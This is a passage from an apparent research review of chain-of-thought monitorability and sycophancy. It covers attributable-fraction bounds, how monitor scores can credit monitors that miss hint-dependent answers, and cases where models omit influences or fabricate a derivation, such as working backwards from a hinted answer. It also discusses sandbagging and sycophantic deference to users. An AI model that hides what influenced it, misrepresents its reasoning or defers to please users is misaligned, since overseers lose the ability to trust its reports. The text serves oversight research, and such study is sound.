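Barez and colleagues answer Zaman and Srivastava by making completeness part of faithfulness. Under their definition, a faithful chain of thought must disclose every critical cause of the answer, though it doesn't have to describe every internal computation. A hint that changed the answer is a critical cause, so a chain of thought that omits it is unfaithful. Both sides agree that the hint is missing, so their disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means.

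Some chains of thought misrepresent how the model reached its answer, which is worse than leaving something out. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The model appeared to derive 4 step by step, but an analysis of its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. The derivation can't be defended as a compressed account, because it presents the steps in an order that the model didn't follow.

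The practical reply to Zaman and Srivastava is that a person or program monitoring a model by reading its reasoning can detect a particular influence only if the text reveals it, whichever route the influence took. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer key and writes a plausible argument for its answer. Even if mediation analysis showed that the key acted entirely through that argument, a monitor that read only the argument wouldn't learn about the key. I find this reply convincing, and Zaman and Srivastava themselves call the hint test a useful measure of reporting.

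The hint studies have shown that information can change an answer without appearing in the chain of thought, so an auditor can't infer from its absence that the model didn't use it. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that an auditor also can't infer from the omission that the chain of thought played no part in producing the answer. How much the omission matters depends on the monitor's task. Someone checking a mathematical proof, for example, needs valid steps but doesn't need to know which hint suggested them.

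Li and colleagues point out that even when a model states the hint, a monitor can fail because the task is too hard for it, and they recommend reporting monitorability for a specified monitor. A chain of thought also doesn't help if it admits to every hint, whether or not the hint changed the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore reward a model both for admitting a cue that changed its answer and for not claiming influence when there was none. This raised their monitor's score by 35 points, but the improvement didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer.

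All these tests plant a cue the researchers already know about. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) notes that stress tests of monitoring mostly study such explicit influences. Karvonen and colleagues planted no hints and found chains of thought that omitted important parts of a model's decision, though they report only examples, not a rate. A chain of thought that reliably mentions professors may still omit a variable name or phrase that changed the model's answer.

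### When the model would have given the same answer

The hint test and mediation analysis don't help with case 2. If the model is already certain of B without the hint, neither the hint nor the reasoning it prompts can make B more likely, so neither effect can be positive.

The chain of thought may be the easiest evidence to test. If it contains the sentence "The professor recommends B, so the answer is B", an auditor can apply Jia and Mu's method by changing B to C in that sentence and having the model continue. If the model now answers C, the sentence's content can affect its answer, which makes it more plausible that it did so in the original run. If the model still answers B, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have detected the conflict with the prompt and worked out the answer independently.

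## Whether repeated sampling can show that one response used the information

In the invented example from earlier, the model answered B in 80 of 100 runs with the professor's sentence and in 50 of 100 runs without it. Someone who received one of those 80 answers may want to know whether the model would have given that answer without the sentence. The runs without the sentence can't settle this, because each run used its own random draws, so any pairing of a run from one set with a run from the other would be arbitrary.

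The two rates do limit how many of the 80 answers could have depended on the sentence.

### The attributable fraction

Suppose every run has a counterpart, meaning the run that would have happened with the other prompt and the same chance events. Each pair then belongs to one of four groups.

| Answer with the information | Answer without it | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| B | Not B | *a* |
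| Not B | B | *b* |
| B | B | *c* |
| Not B | Not B | *d* |

The answers that depended on the information are those in the first group. We can't observe *a* directly, but we can measure the rate of B with the information, p₁₁, and the rate without it, p₀₁. (The second subscript means that the model writes a chain of thought before answering.)

p₁₁ = *a* + *c*

p₀₁ = *b* + *c*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a* = p₁₁ − p₀₁ + *b*. Since *b* can't be negative, *a* is at least p₁₁ − p₀₁. Dividing by p₁₁ gives the attributable fraction, the smallest share of the B answers that must have depended on the information:

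R = max(0, p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

There is also an upper bound. The first group can't be larger than p₁₁, and it can't be larger than 1 − p₀₁, the share of runs that don't give B without the information. So the share of B answers that depended on the information is at most

min(1, (1 − p₀₁) / p₁₁)

If p₁₁ = 0.9 and p₀₁ = 0.7, R is 0.2/0.9, or 22%, and the upper bound is 0.3/0.9, or 33%. At the lower bound, in 100 runs, the hint changes 20 other answers to B and never changes a B to another answer. At the upper bound, it changes 30 other answers to B and 10 Bs to other answers, perhaps because the professor's opinion sometimes makes the model less confident in an answer it would have given. Both cases produce 90 Bs with the hint and 70 without it.

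Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that narrowing these bounds requires further assumptions. If the information never prevents the outcome, *b* is zero and R is the exact share. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk. Doubling the risk makes R one half, so any larger increase makes it more likely than not that a given patient would have stayed well without the exposure. A hint that raised the rate of B from 40% to 90% would pass this test, with an R of 56%.

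Sampling can show that a single response depended on the information in one situation, when the model never gives that answer without it. R is then 1, and every response with that answer depended on the information. A leaked password comes close to this, because the model has almost no chance of guessing it. Even so, finding no correct guesses in 100 runs without the information only shows that the true rate is probably below about 3%.

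### Excess cases and caused cases

These formulas come from epidemiology, where Greenland and Robins pointed out in 1988 that people were misreading them. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains their distinction between two kinds of patient. An excess case is someone who would not have had the disease by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is anyone for whom the exposure was a cause of the disease, even if another cause would have produced it later. All excess cases are etiologic, but an etiologic case is not an excess case if the patient would have had the disease by the end of the study anyway.

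*Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that may cause asthma in some workers who would have developed it anyway before the study ended. The usual calculation leaves these workers out, so it generally understates how much asthma the allergen caused, and by an unknown amount. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the attributable fraction as the probability that an exposure contributed to one person's disease.

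The error also affects what people infer about other causes. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some people have concluded from an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors that known causes don't account for the other 75% of cases. But known factors may also have contributed to some of those cases.

The model in case 2 that copies the professor's answer is like the worker who would have developed asthma anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model follows a correct hint in 80% of runs and, independently of this, can find the right answer without the hint in 25% of runs. It is therefore right 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it. The model followed the hint in 94% of its correct answers (80% of runs), but it would have been wrong without the hint in only 71%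 of them (60% of runs).

The upper bound in this example is 0.75/0.85, or 88%, but the model followed the hint in a larger share of its correct answers. This is possible because the bound limits only counterfactual dependence. When backups exist, R is still a minimum for the share of answers that the information influenced, but there is no maximum below 100%.

### Scores for monitors

R has become important in AI oversight because researchers use it to score programs that monitor chains of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that OpenAI now reports such scores in the system cards it publishes with its reasoning models. The monitor reads a chain of thought and flags it if it shows that a hint or other planted information influenced the answer. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*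 (2026) notes, nobody can label the individual responses that the information caused, so the score asks whether the monitor flags enough of them:

sensitivity = min(1, share of target answers flagged / R)

The full score multiplies this by the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor correctly leaves a response unflagged when the information was absent, and how often it does so when the information was present but the model gave a different answer. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0.

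The sensitivity term can give a monitor a full score even if it misses most of the answers that depended on the hint. Suppose the monitor flags 56 of the 80 B answers in our example. R is 37.5%, so at least 30 of the answers depended on the hint, and the monitor gets a full score because it flagged more than 30. But all 24 answers it didn't flag could be among the 30 that depended on the hint, in which case it flagged only 6 of those 30.

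Fu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If *s* is the share of target answers that the monitor flags, the share it catches among those that truly depended on the information lies between

max(0, (*s* + R − 1) / R) and min(1, *s* / R)

The upper limit is the sensitivity term. In our example, the limits are 20% and 100%. The two limits are equal only when the model never gives the answer without the information. Researchers at OpenAI published equivalent bounds in the same month, October 2026.

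Fu and colleagues then trained three models, of 4 to 24 billion parameters, to describe the role of planted information in their reasoning. They compared three training methods using three monitors. The score based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the score based on the lower limit rose in 26. The two scores could still move in opposite directions on individual tasks. On one set of logic questions, training raised the upper-limit score by 12 points and lowered the lower-limit score by 6.

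One of their methods also shows why a higher score may not mean a more accurate chain of thought. It rewards the model for citing the hint when it gives the hinted answer, and penalises it for giving that answer without citing the hint. A model that worked out the answer independently would therefore lose reward for leaving the hint out, which could teach it to credit hints that made no difference. The score wouldn't reveal this, because it checks for false alarms only among responses that give other answers.

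The scores are also sensitive to chance. Even when a hint has no effect, the model will give the hinted answer slightly more often with the hint than without it in nearly half of all experiments. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability appeared to fall late in one training run on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They concluded that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and that they were scoring the monitor on noise. They now use some of the samples to decide whether the information had an effect and the rest to calculate the score.

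Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, calculated R from only four responses per question in each condition. With so few responses, if a model is right half the time and a hint has no effect, the hint will still appear to have a positive effect 36% of the time. They reduced the problem by keeping only questions with an apparent effect in all three versions of a model and averaging over many questions, but an estimate of R for any one of those questions would still mean very little.

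### Why there are few safe examples of non-use

To check a monitor for false alarms, researchers need responses in which the model did not use the information. A response that would have been the same without the information may not qualify, because the model may still have used it, as in case 2. If researchers include such a response, a monitor that correctly detects the use will be counted as raising a false alarm.

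In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) also reject two other ways to find responses that didn't use the hint. If the model saw the hint and gave a different answer, the hint may have pushed it towards that answer. If the model never saw the hint, it certainly didn't use it, but then a monitor can do well just by checking whether the chain of thought repeats the hint.

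Bürger and colleagues therefore leave false alarms out of their score. They acknowledge that a model could then get a perfect score by claiming that everything in the prompt influenced it. The OpenAI score penalises indiscriminate flagging, but some of the cases it counts as negatives may not be, so neither choice is satisfactory.

### When a model needs its chain of thought

Bürger and colleagues used R to test the idea that if a model needs to reason in writing, a monitor should be able to see what influenced it. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues had argued that monitors fail when a model doesn't need its chain of thought, because the text may then be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. Bürger and colleagues reply that a model may need the text for one part of a task but not another. They distinguish four levels of necessity, which the table illustrates with a monitor that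 checks whether a patient's age influenced a diagnosis.

| Level | What the model needs the chain of thought for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without any reasoning text |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one step at the end |
| 2 | Processing the monitored factor | Age subtly biases the written reasoning, and its influence can't be applied separately |
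| 3.m | At least *m* consecutive steps devoted mainly to that factor | The model has to reason about age at length |

Each step here is the computation that produces one token. Even at the last level, the model could in principle write about something else while it reasons about age.

For level 0, the researchers divide the share of chains of thought that present a factor as influential by R, and cap the result at 1. A score below 1 means that the factor must have influenced responses more often than the chains of thought present it as influential. The level 1 score is calculated the same way, but includes only cases in which the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a chain of thought. Both scores require a total effect above 0.08. The researchers assume that a factor with an effect this large is important enough for a chain of thought to mention.

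They used four datasets:

- Exam questions with hints, where the target is the hinted answer.
- Real thyroid patients' records, with 22 attributes and 10 possible diagnoses.
- Synthetic patient interviews, with 48 possible diagnoses.
- Records of Olympic athletes, with eight attributes, from which the model has to identify one of 14 sports.

In the last three tasks, the target is the correct answer. These tasks are hard enough that the models do much better with a chain of thought, and they have too many options for guessing to work well.

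The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, with 50 to 100 records for each diagnosis or sport the researchers selected. To measure an attribute's effect, they deleted it from the prompt and compared the rates of correct answers. They discarded attributes that had little apparent effect in a smaller initial sample. For the rest, they used 2,000 chains of thought with the attribute and 2,000 without it, half to select the cases and half to calculate the scores. A second model classified whether each chain of thought used the attribute in its reasoning or merely repeated it from the prompt. Its labels matched human labels about 93% to 95% of the time. The researchers also read ten of the relevant chains of thought for each failure they found, and agreed with the second model's label on all of them.

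On the thyroid records, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and the attribute "query on thyroxine", which records whether there is a query about the patient's use of that drug, influenced at least 24%. The model needed its chain of thought to reach these answers, but the chain of thought almost never described either attribute as an influence, and both scores were close to zero. In the patient interviews, the level 1 scores for sex and age were also well below 1. Two smaller shortfalls, for a family history of anaemia and for the host city of the Games, were not statistically significant.

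The 19% and 24% are averages over the records that passed the filters, not over all patients. For one diagnosis, a mild form of underactive thyroid, 13 records qualified for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the content of the deleted words. Yang and colleagues found that harmless paraphrases changed about as many medical answers as swapping a patient's sex did. If deleting almost any phrase would have lowered accuracy on some of these records, there was less for the chain of thought to report. Bürger and colleagues counted an attribute only if it had an effect in more than five records with the same diagnosis, which rules out a fluke in a single prompt. A comparison with neutral deletions of the same length would be more convincing evidence that the content mattered.

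They then tested whether these attributes could have influenced the answer at the end, after the model had finished the necessary reasoning. They took chains of thought written without the attribute and interrupted each one at 20 points to make the model answer, which showed the earliest point at which it had settled on an answer. At that point they inserted the attribute into the prompt without changing the text or internal states of the chain of thought. The model then had a single step to take the attribute into account.

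This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. When the researchers kept the text but let the model recompute its internal states, the figures were 8% and 22%. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning, which puts these failures at level 2. However, the test could understate the attribute's direct effect, because an answer the model has just settled on may be hard to change in one step.

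The experiments don't show how the attributes affected the reasoning. The attributes may have biased it slightly throughout. Or the model may have applied different normal ranges for men and women without mentioning it, as a doctor might, or reasoned about the attribute internally while writing about something else.

Bürger and colleagues state several limits of their study. They studied harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. The sampling took about 5,000 hours on specialised processors, which restricted them to models with at most 31 billion parameters. Their idea of an important factor is vague, and their scoring method relies on assuming that a factor is important if it has a measurable effect. They expect monitoring to work at level 3.m when *m* is large enough, but they haven't tested this.

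### Labels for single responses

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, run their models at temperature 0, which avoids the problem of random draws and lets them label each response. They add a hint that gives the correct answer, and say that the model relied on the hint if its answer changes to the hinted one. They use these labels to train monitors that see only the run with the hint.

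One study tested whether monitoring still works when a model reasons in internal states instead of text. It used versions of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained further to rely on hints. In most comparisons, the best monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random response that relied on the hint above one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing. For the model that reasons in text, the probe scored 0.91 on a set of maths problems it had not been trained on and 0.76 on a new set of everyday social questions. For one of the models that reason internally, it scored only 0.53 on the social questions.

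Monitors that read the text did well on maths because the reasoning often contradicted the answer. When the model had relied on the hint, its answer differed from its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, the corresponding mismatch rates were closer, at 26% and 7%, because the model could write plausible support for almost any answer.

These labels follow the counterfactual definition and are easy to overinterpret. After the extra training, the model that reasons in text solved 59.5% of the maths problems without a hint and 98.6% with one. It may well have copied the hint on nearly all of them. If so, the label "did not rely on the hint" mostly marks problems the model could have solved alone. A monitor trained on such labels could learn to detect whether the model needed the hint rather than whether the model used it. The finding also comes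 from models trained to follow hints, and the researchers acknowledge that natural reliance may look different.

### What would support a claim about one response

Fixing the random draws also works for a model that samples its answers, but the result depends on how the sampler turns those draws into text. Suppose the sampler chooses a single-token answer using a random number between 0 and 1. With the hint, any number below 0.9 gives B. Without the hint, one sampler gives B for numbers below 0.7, while another gives B for numbers above 0.3, so both produce B 70% of the time. If the number was 0.1, the response depended on the hint only with the second sampler. Over many runs, the share of B answers given with the hint that depended on it is 22% for the first sampler, which is the lower bound, and 33% for the second, which is the upper bound.

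On Beckers's account, the model would have drawn its answer afresh without the hint, so each B answer had the same 30% chance of coming out differently. Fu and colleagues allow a claim about a single run if the experimenter specifies how the chance events carry over to the run without the hint and replays them exactly, but they warn that using the same random seed doesn't guarantee this.

Bürger and colleagues object to labelling single responses, even with a fixed seed or at temperature 0. Any change to the prompt can alter an early token and send a long chain of thought in another direction, so deleting information may change the answer even if the model treats that information as irrelevant. They add that two responses with identical text could receive opposite labels. If the deletion changes the answer at temperature 0, the answer did depend on the information by the counterfactual definition,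 but the change doesn't show that the information gave the model a reason for its answer.

Internal evidence could help with that, and with backups. An auditor can rerun the model on a recorded response without further sampling, because the tokens are already fixed. During the rerun, the auditor could replace the activations that carry the hint and see whether the probability of the recorded answer falls. This would test the hint's influence at that point in that response. It would miss any earlier influence on the wording of the reasoning, so the auditor would have to repeat the test at earlier tokens.

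Added assumptions are of limited help. If we assume that the hint never turns a B into another answer, then exactly 22% of the B answers in our example depended on the hint, but we still don't know which ones. If we pick a B answer at random, there is a 22% probability that it depended on the hint. That figure no longer applies if the auditor picked the response because its chain of thought mentions the professor.

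## Whether following a user's opinion is use of evidence or deference

Suppose a doctor tells a model "I think this is lupus", and the model changes its diagnosis from arthritis to lupus. If the model would have stayed with arthritis without the remark, then it used the doctor's opinion under the counterfactual definition. The doctor has examined the patient, so the opinion is evidence, and a model that ignored it would give worse advice. The hint test can't distinguish use of evidence from deference, because a model can admit to following an opinion that deserved no weight.

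Sycophancy therefore has to be defined as more than using the opinion. One test is whether the model gave the opinion the weight it deserved. Another is whether the model treated the opinion as evidence about the disease or as a sign of what the doctor wanted to hear. These tests can give different results, because a model that agrees with everyone to please them will sometimes change its answer exactly as much as the evidence warrants, and a model that ignores people's wishes may still trust doctors too much.

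### The weight an opinion deserves

If we know how reliable a source is, Bayes' rule gives the weight its opinion deserves. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the model is 80% confident in B. A source that is right 70% of the time then says A. The source had a 30% chance of saying A if B is correct, and a 70% chance if A is correct. The warranted confidence in B is now

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

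So the model should become less confident but still answer B. If its confidence in B falls to 40% instead, it will switch to A. Its confidence will then have dropped 40 percentage points when the evidence warranted a drop of 17, as if the source were right 86% of the time.

The same switch is warranted if the model was less sure to begin with.

| Confidence in B at first | Warranted confidence in B after the source says A | Warranted answer |
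|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | A |
| 80% | 63% | B |
| 95% | 89% | B |

A model that starts at 95% and falls to 60% has also overshot, but it still answers B, so anyone who counts only changed answers will miss it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran this kind of experiment on models that are now old, including Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it what a fictitious second language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. Compared with the Bayesian standard, the models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. The models also favoured their own earlier answers. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they showed it.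 The advice supposedly came from a machine, so a model can overweight advice even when there is no user opinion to defer to.

In an ordinary conversation, nobody states how often the user is right. A measure of sycophancy has to make some assumption about it.

### Opposite opinions on the same question

The simplest assumption is that a bare opinion deserves no weight. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a sentence such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case" to a question and keep everything else fixed. Their score is

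S = log₁₀ [(p(yes, when nudged towards yes) + τ) / (p(yes, when nudged towards no) + τ)]

where τ is 0.000001 and prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 60% of questions when nudged towards yes and to 30% when nudged towards no, S is about 0.3. A score of 0 means that the direction of the nudge made no difference to how often the model said yes.

They tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets. On moral conflicts described on Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Firmer opinions generally had more effect, especially when phrased as commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A". With that wording, Mistral scored 5.97 when it had to choose the better of two responses. A model can score that high only if it almost never chose A when nudged away from it, and the size of the score then depends mostly on τ. If τ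 were 0.001, the same answers would score about 3.

Bhalla and Gligorić argue that the added sentence contains only the user's confidence, with no facts or arguments, so any shift is a response to social pressure. This is reasonable when the user has read the same Reddit post as the model and knows nothing more, but it fails for the doctor. Even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would get a positive score if users' opinions were somewhat reliable. Suppose users are right 70% of the time and the reasoner's initial confidence in "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The reasoner should then say yes to 70% of the questions when the user says yes and to 30% when the user says no, which gives an S of 0.37.

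In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) make it more plausible to assume that a user's opinion should have zero weight as evidence. They choose claims about which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and discard prompts that contain new evidence. They then measure how much the confidence expressed in a response shifts with the confidence expressed by the user, with both in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A score of 20 means that the response's log-odds shift about a fifth as much as the user's. In August 2026, scores for leading models ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2.

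The same two models scored 19 and 70 when the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim. The researchers kept only tasks where the truth of the claim mattered, such as writing a report to justify discharging a patient. An opinion can therefore also affect a response by becoming a premise of the task, without changing the model's assessment of its truth.

Both teams acknowledge that a model could get a good score by ignoring everything users tell it.

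### The user's opinion and a stranger's

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, start from the opposite assumption, that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. To separate this from deference, they compare the user's opinion with the same opinion held by someone else. A model estimates the probability of an outcome X given some evidence E, for example that an action is socially acceptable given the country where it takes place. It does so with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party who believes X, and with a user who believes X. The extra influence of the user is

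user effect = log-odds of X when the user believes it − log-odds of X when the third party believes it

The table shows the results for three of their models when they asked for a probability directly.

| Model | Effect of a third party's belief | Further effect when the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

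An effect of 1.16 would raise a probability of 50% to 76%, while an effect of 0.07 would raise it to 52%. For GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the total shift appeared when a stranger held the opinion. An experiment without the stranger would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues suspect that when a prompt quotes only someone who believes X, it also suggests that the user leans towards X. If so, subtracting the third party's effect removes some of the sycophancy along with the evidence. A user's opinion may also deserve more weight than a stranger's, as the doctor's does.

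Their second measure asks whether the opinion makes the model's probabilities less coherent. The model states how likely X is, and how likely the evidence would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of X to which these answers commit it:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

The researchers measure how far the model's actual estimate is from P*, and whether the distance grows when the user believes X. But P* accounts only for E, not for the user's opinion. If a model gives X a prior probability of 40% and estimates that E is twice as likely when X is true as when it is false, P* is 57%, whether the user is an expert or a child. So by this measure, the user's opinion again deserves no weight.

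When a model's estimate was already above P* and the user's belief in X raised it further, the error necessarily grew. When the estimate was too low, the user's belief usually brought it closer to P*. Atwell and colleagues rightly do not count this as better reasoning, since the opinion happened to offset a different mistake.

### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for a special user effect is that developers train models to win people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the language model learns to agree with users.

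Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the reward, and let β be the strength of the training. In an idealised version of the training,

increase in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

The covariance and the average are taken over the responses the model would have given before this training. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. Suppose 20% of the original responses agree, and their average is twice that of the correcting ones. Agreement then rises to (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or 33%. If the original model never agrees, agreement stays at 0%.

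To test the condition, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many questions that included a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses earned a higher reward on average. They then had a model generate several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the rest. A model was also more sycophantic after the full training than before it.

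This is good evidence that training on human preferences can increase deference, but weaker evidence that the trained model agrees in order to please. On most questions, the reward favoured the correction. Shapira and colleagues also point out that raters may prefer an agreeing response because they share the user's misconception. Training would then reward a common mistake, even if no rater valued agreement for its own sake.

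### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

If a model agrees with an opinion in order to please the user, its agreement should depend on whether the opinion is the user's and whether the user will see the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests both factors on four leading models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those that the models answered correctly. They then added a sentence to each question endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as the most plausible.

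The models followed this claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unspecified friend or stranger, in line with the user effect in BASIL. But they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook. Answers returned by a lookup tool were particularly influential, and for most models a user's report of what the tool had returned was nearly as influential.

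The researchers also told the models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed more reliable sources more often. A model can be justified in following a claim that turns out to be false. Suppose a question has ten options and a source is right 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other options. Its endorsement of an option multiplies the odds of that option against any other by 81. A model that was 95% sure of its own answer and gave the endorsed option the other 5% should switch. The study therefore judges an update by the evidence the model had, not by whether the new answer is correct.

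In the next experiment, the prompt said that a university professor, or another source, favoured one wrong answer and that the user believed another. The researchers also swapped the two answers, in case one was more tempting than the other. When models abandoned their original answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to explain if the models were mainly deferring to the user, whose answer they could have chosen instead.

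The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. To check that the models hadn't ignored the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the response and gave them a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response. The models could distinguish the two conditions and act on the difference.

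Even so, the private grader is a limited test of the approval-seeking account. The instructions in both conditions said that only factual correctness affected the score, which may have weakened any tendency to please. More importantly, a model that training has made deferential may defer no matter who is reading, much as a polite person may stay polite in an anonymous survey. The experiment counts against the idea that the model adjusts its answer to its current audience, but not against the idea that training on approval made it deferential.

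### When less deference means less updating

Measured by how often it adopted the user's position, Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Adopted the user's position | Adopted a credible source's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

But Opus 5 also rarely followed credible sources. On half of the questions in this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source endorsed the right answer, so Opus 5 missed some correct answers by keeping its own. The credibility of the source changed how often Opus 5 followed it by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. On these figures, Opus 5 is less likely to change its answer but no better at telling good evidence from bad.

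The difference between the models could reflect how sure each was of its first answer. To rule this out, the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy within each model by instructing it not to be overly agreeable and, in two small open models, by changing the activations. Sycophancy fell, and so did the adoption of credible sources' positions. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four leading models and 0.90 for the open ones.

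Part of this correlation has a simpler explanation. Apart from the tool results, every claim reached the model in the user's message, so "A professor says the answer is C" is also a claim by the user. One instruction was to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, and a model that followed it would have reason to doubt the user's report of what the professor said.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

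To see whether deference and updating depend on the same parts of a model, the researchers altered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model gave in to a user, and estimated how much less likely those responses would become if they set each weight (parameter) to zero. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the billions of weights, they then zeroed 1,000 of the unprotected ones with the largest estimated effects.

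On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size hardly changed either rate. The models kept most of their other abilities, including learning the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, but both also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it endorsed, before and after the removal.

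| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 (−40%) | 24.97 → 15.91 (−36%) |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 (−50%) | 19.06 → 13.29 (−30%) |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |

In Llama, the treatment for sycophancy weakened correct updating from reliable sources more than it weakened deference to users' mistakes. In Qwen, it weakened deference more.

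The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources and no user opinions. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1% of its weights with that set.

### Whether shared weights mean one process

These results show that the two behaviours share some mechanisms, but not that sycophancy is just updating with too much weight on the user. To adopt any claim of the form "the answer is C", a model has to detect which option the sentence names and raise that option's score. It needs those steps whether it gives the claim weight because the source seems reliable or because the user wants agreement, so disabling them would disrupt both behaviours.

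The selection method could easily have picked out such common steps. The protected examples included no updates from reliable sources, so nothing stopped it from removing weights that all updating needs. A stronger test would protect those updates as well. If sycophancy still fell and warranted updating didn't, the model would have to treat the two differently somewhere in its computation. Sycophancy and updating may also use some separate weights. When the researchers repeated the selection for sycophancy with new examples, the two sycophancy sets shared 85% of their weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, about twice the overlap between sycophancy and updating.

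*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic agreement, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, with genuine agreement, where the claim is true. The model knew the answers to the questions used. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the activation directions that marked the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 they were nearly orthogonal, with a similarity of about 0.07. Pushing the activations along the direction for sycophantic agreement made such agreement more common and hardly affected genuine agreement.

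This is evidence against a single overactive tendency to agree, but it doesn't contradict the updating account. When the user is right and the model already knows the answer, the model has nothing to update and would have given the same answer anyway (case 2). The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the statement is true, so the directions may partly reflect what the model knows about the facts. A more direct test would compare following a user's unsupported opinion with following a reliable correction.

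The answer may also depend on the model and on the kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B has a more unified representation of deference on factual questions and deference on matters of opinion, while Llama 3.1 8B represents the two more distinctly. Removing the 1,000 weights also didn't consistently reduce flattering feedback or excessive validation of users' feelings.

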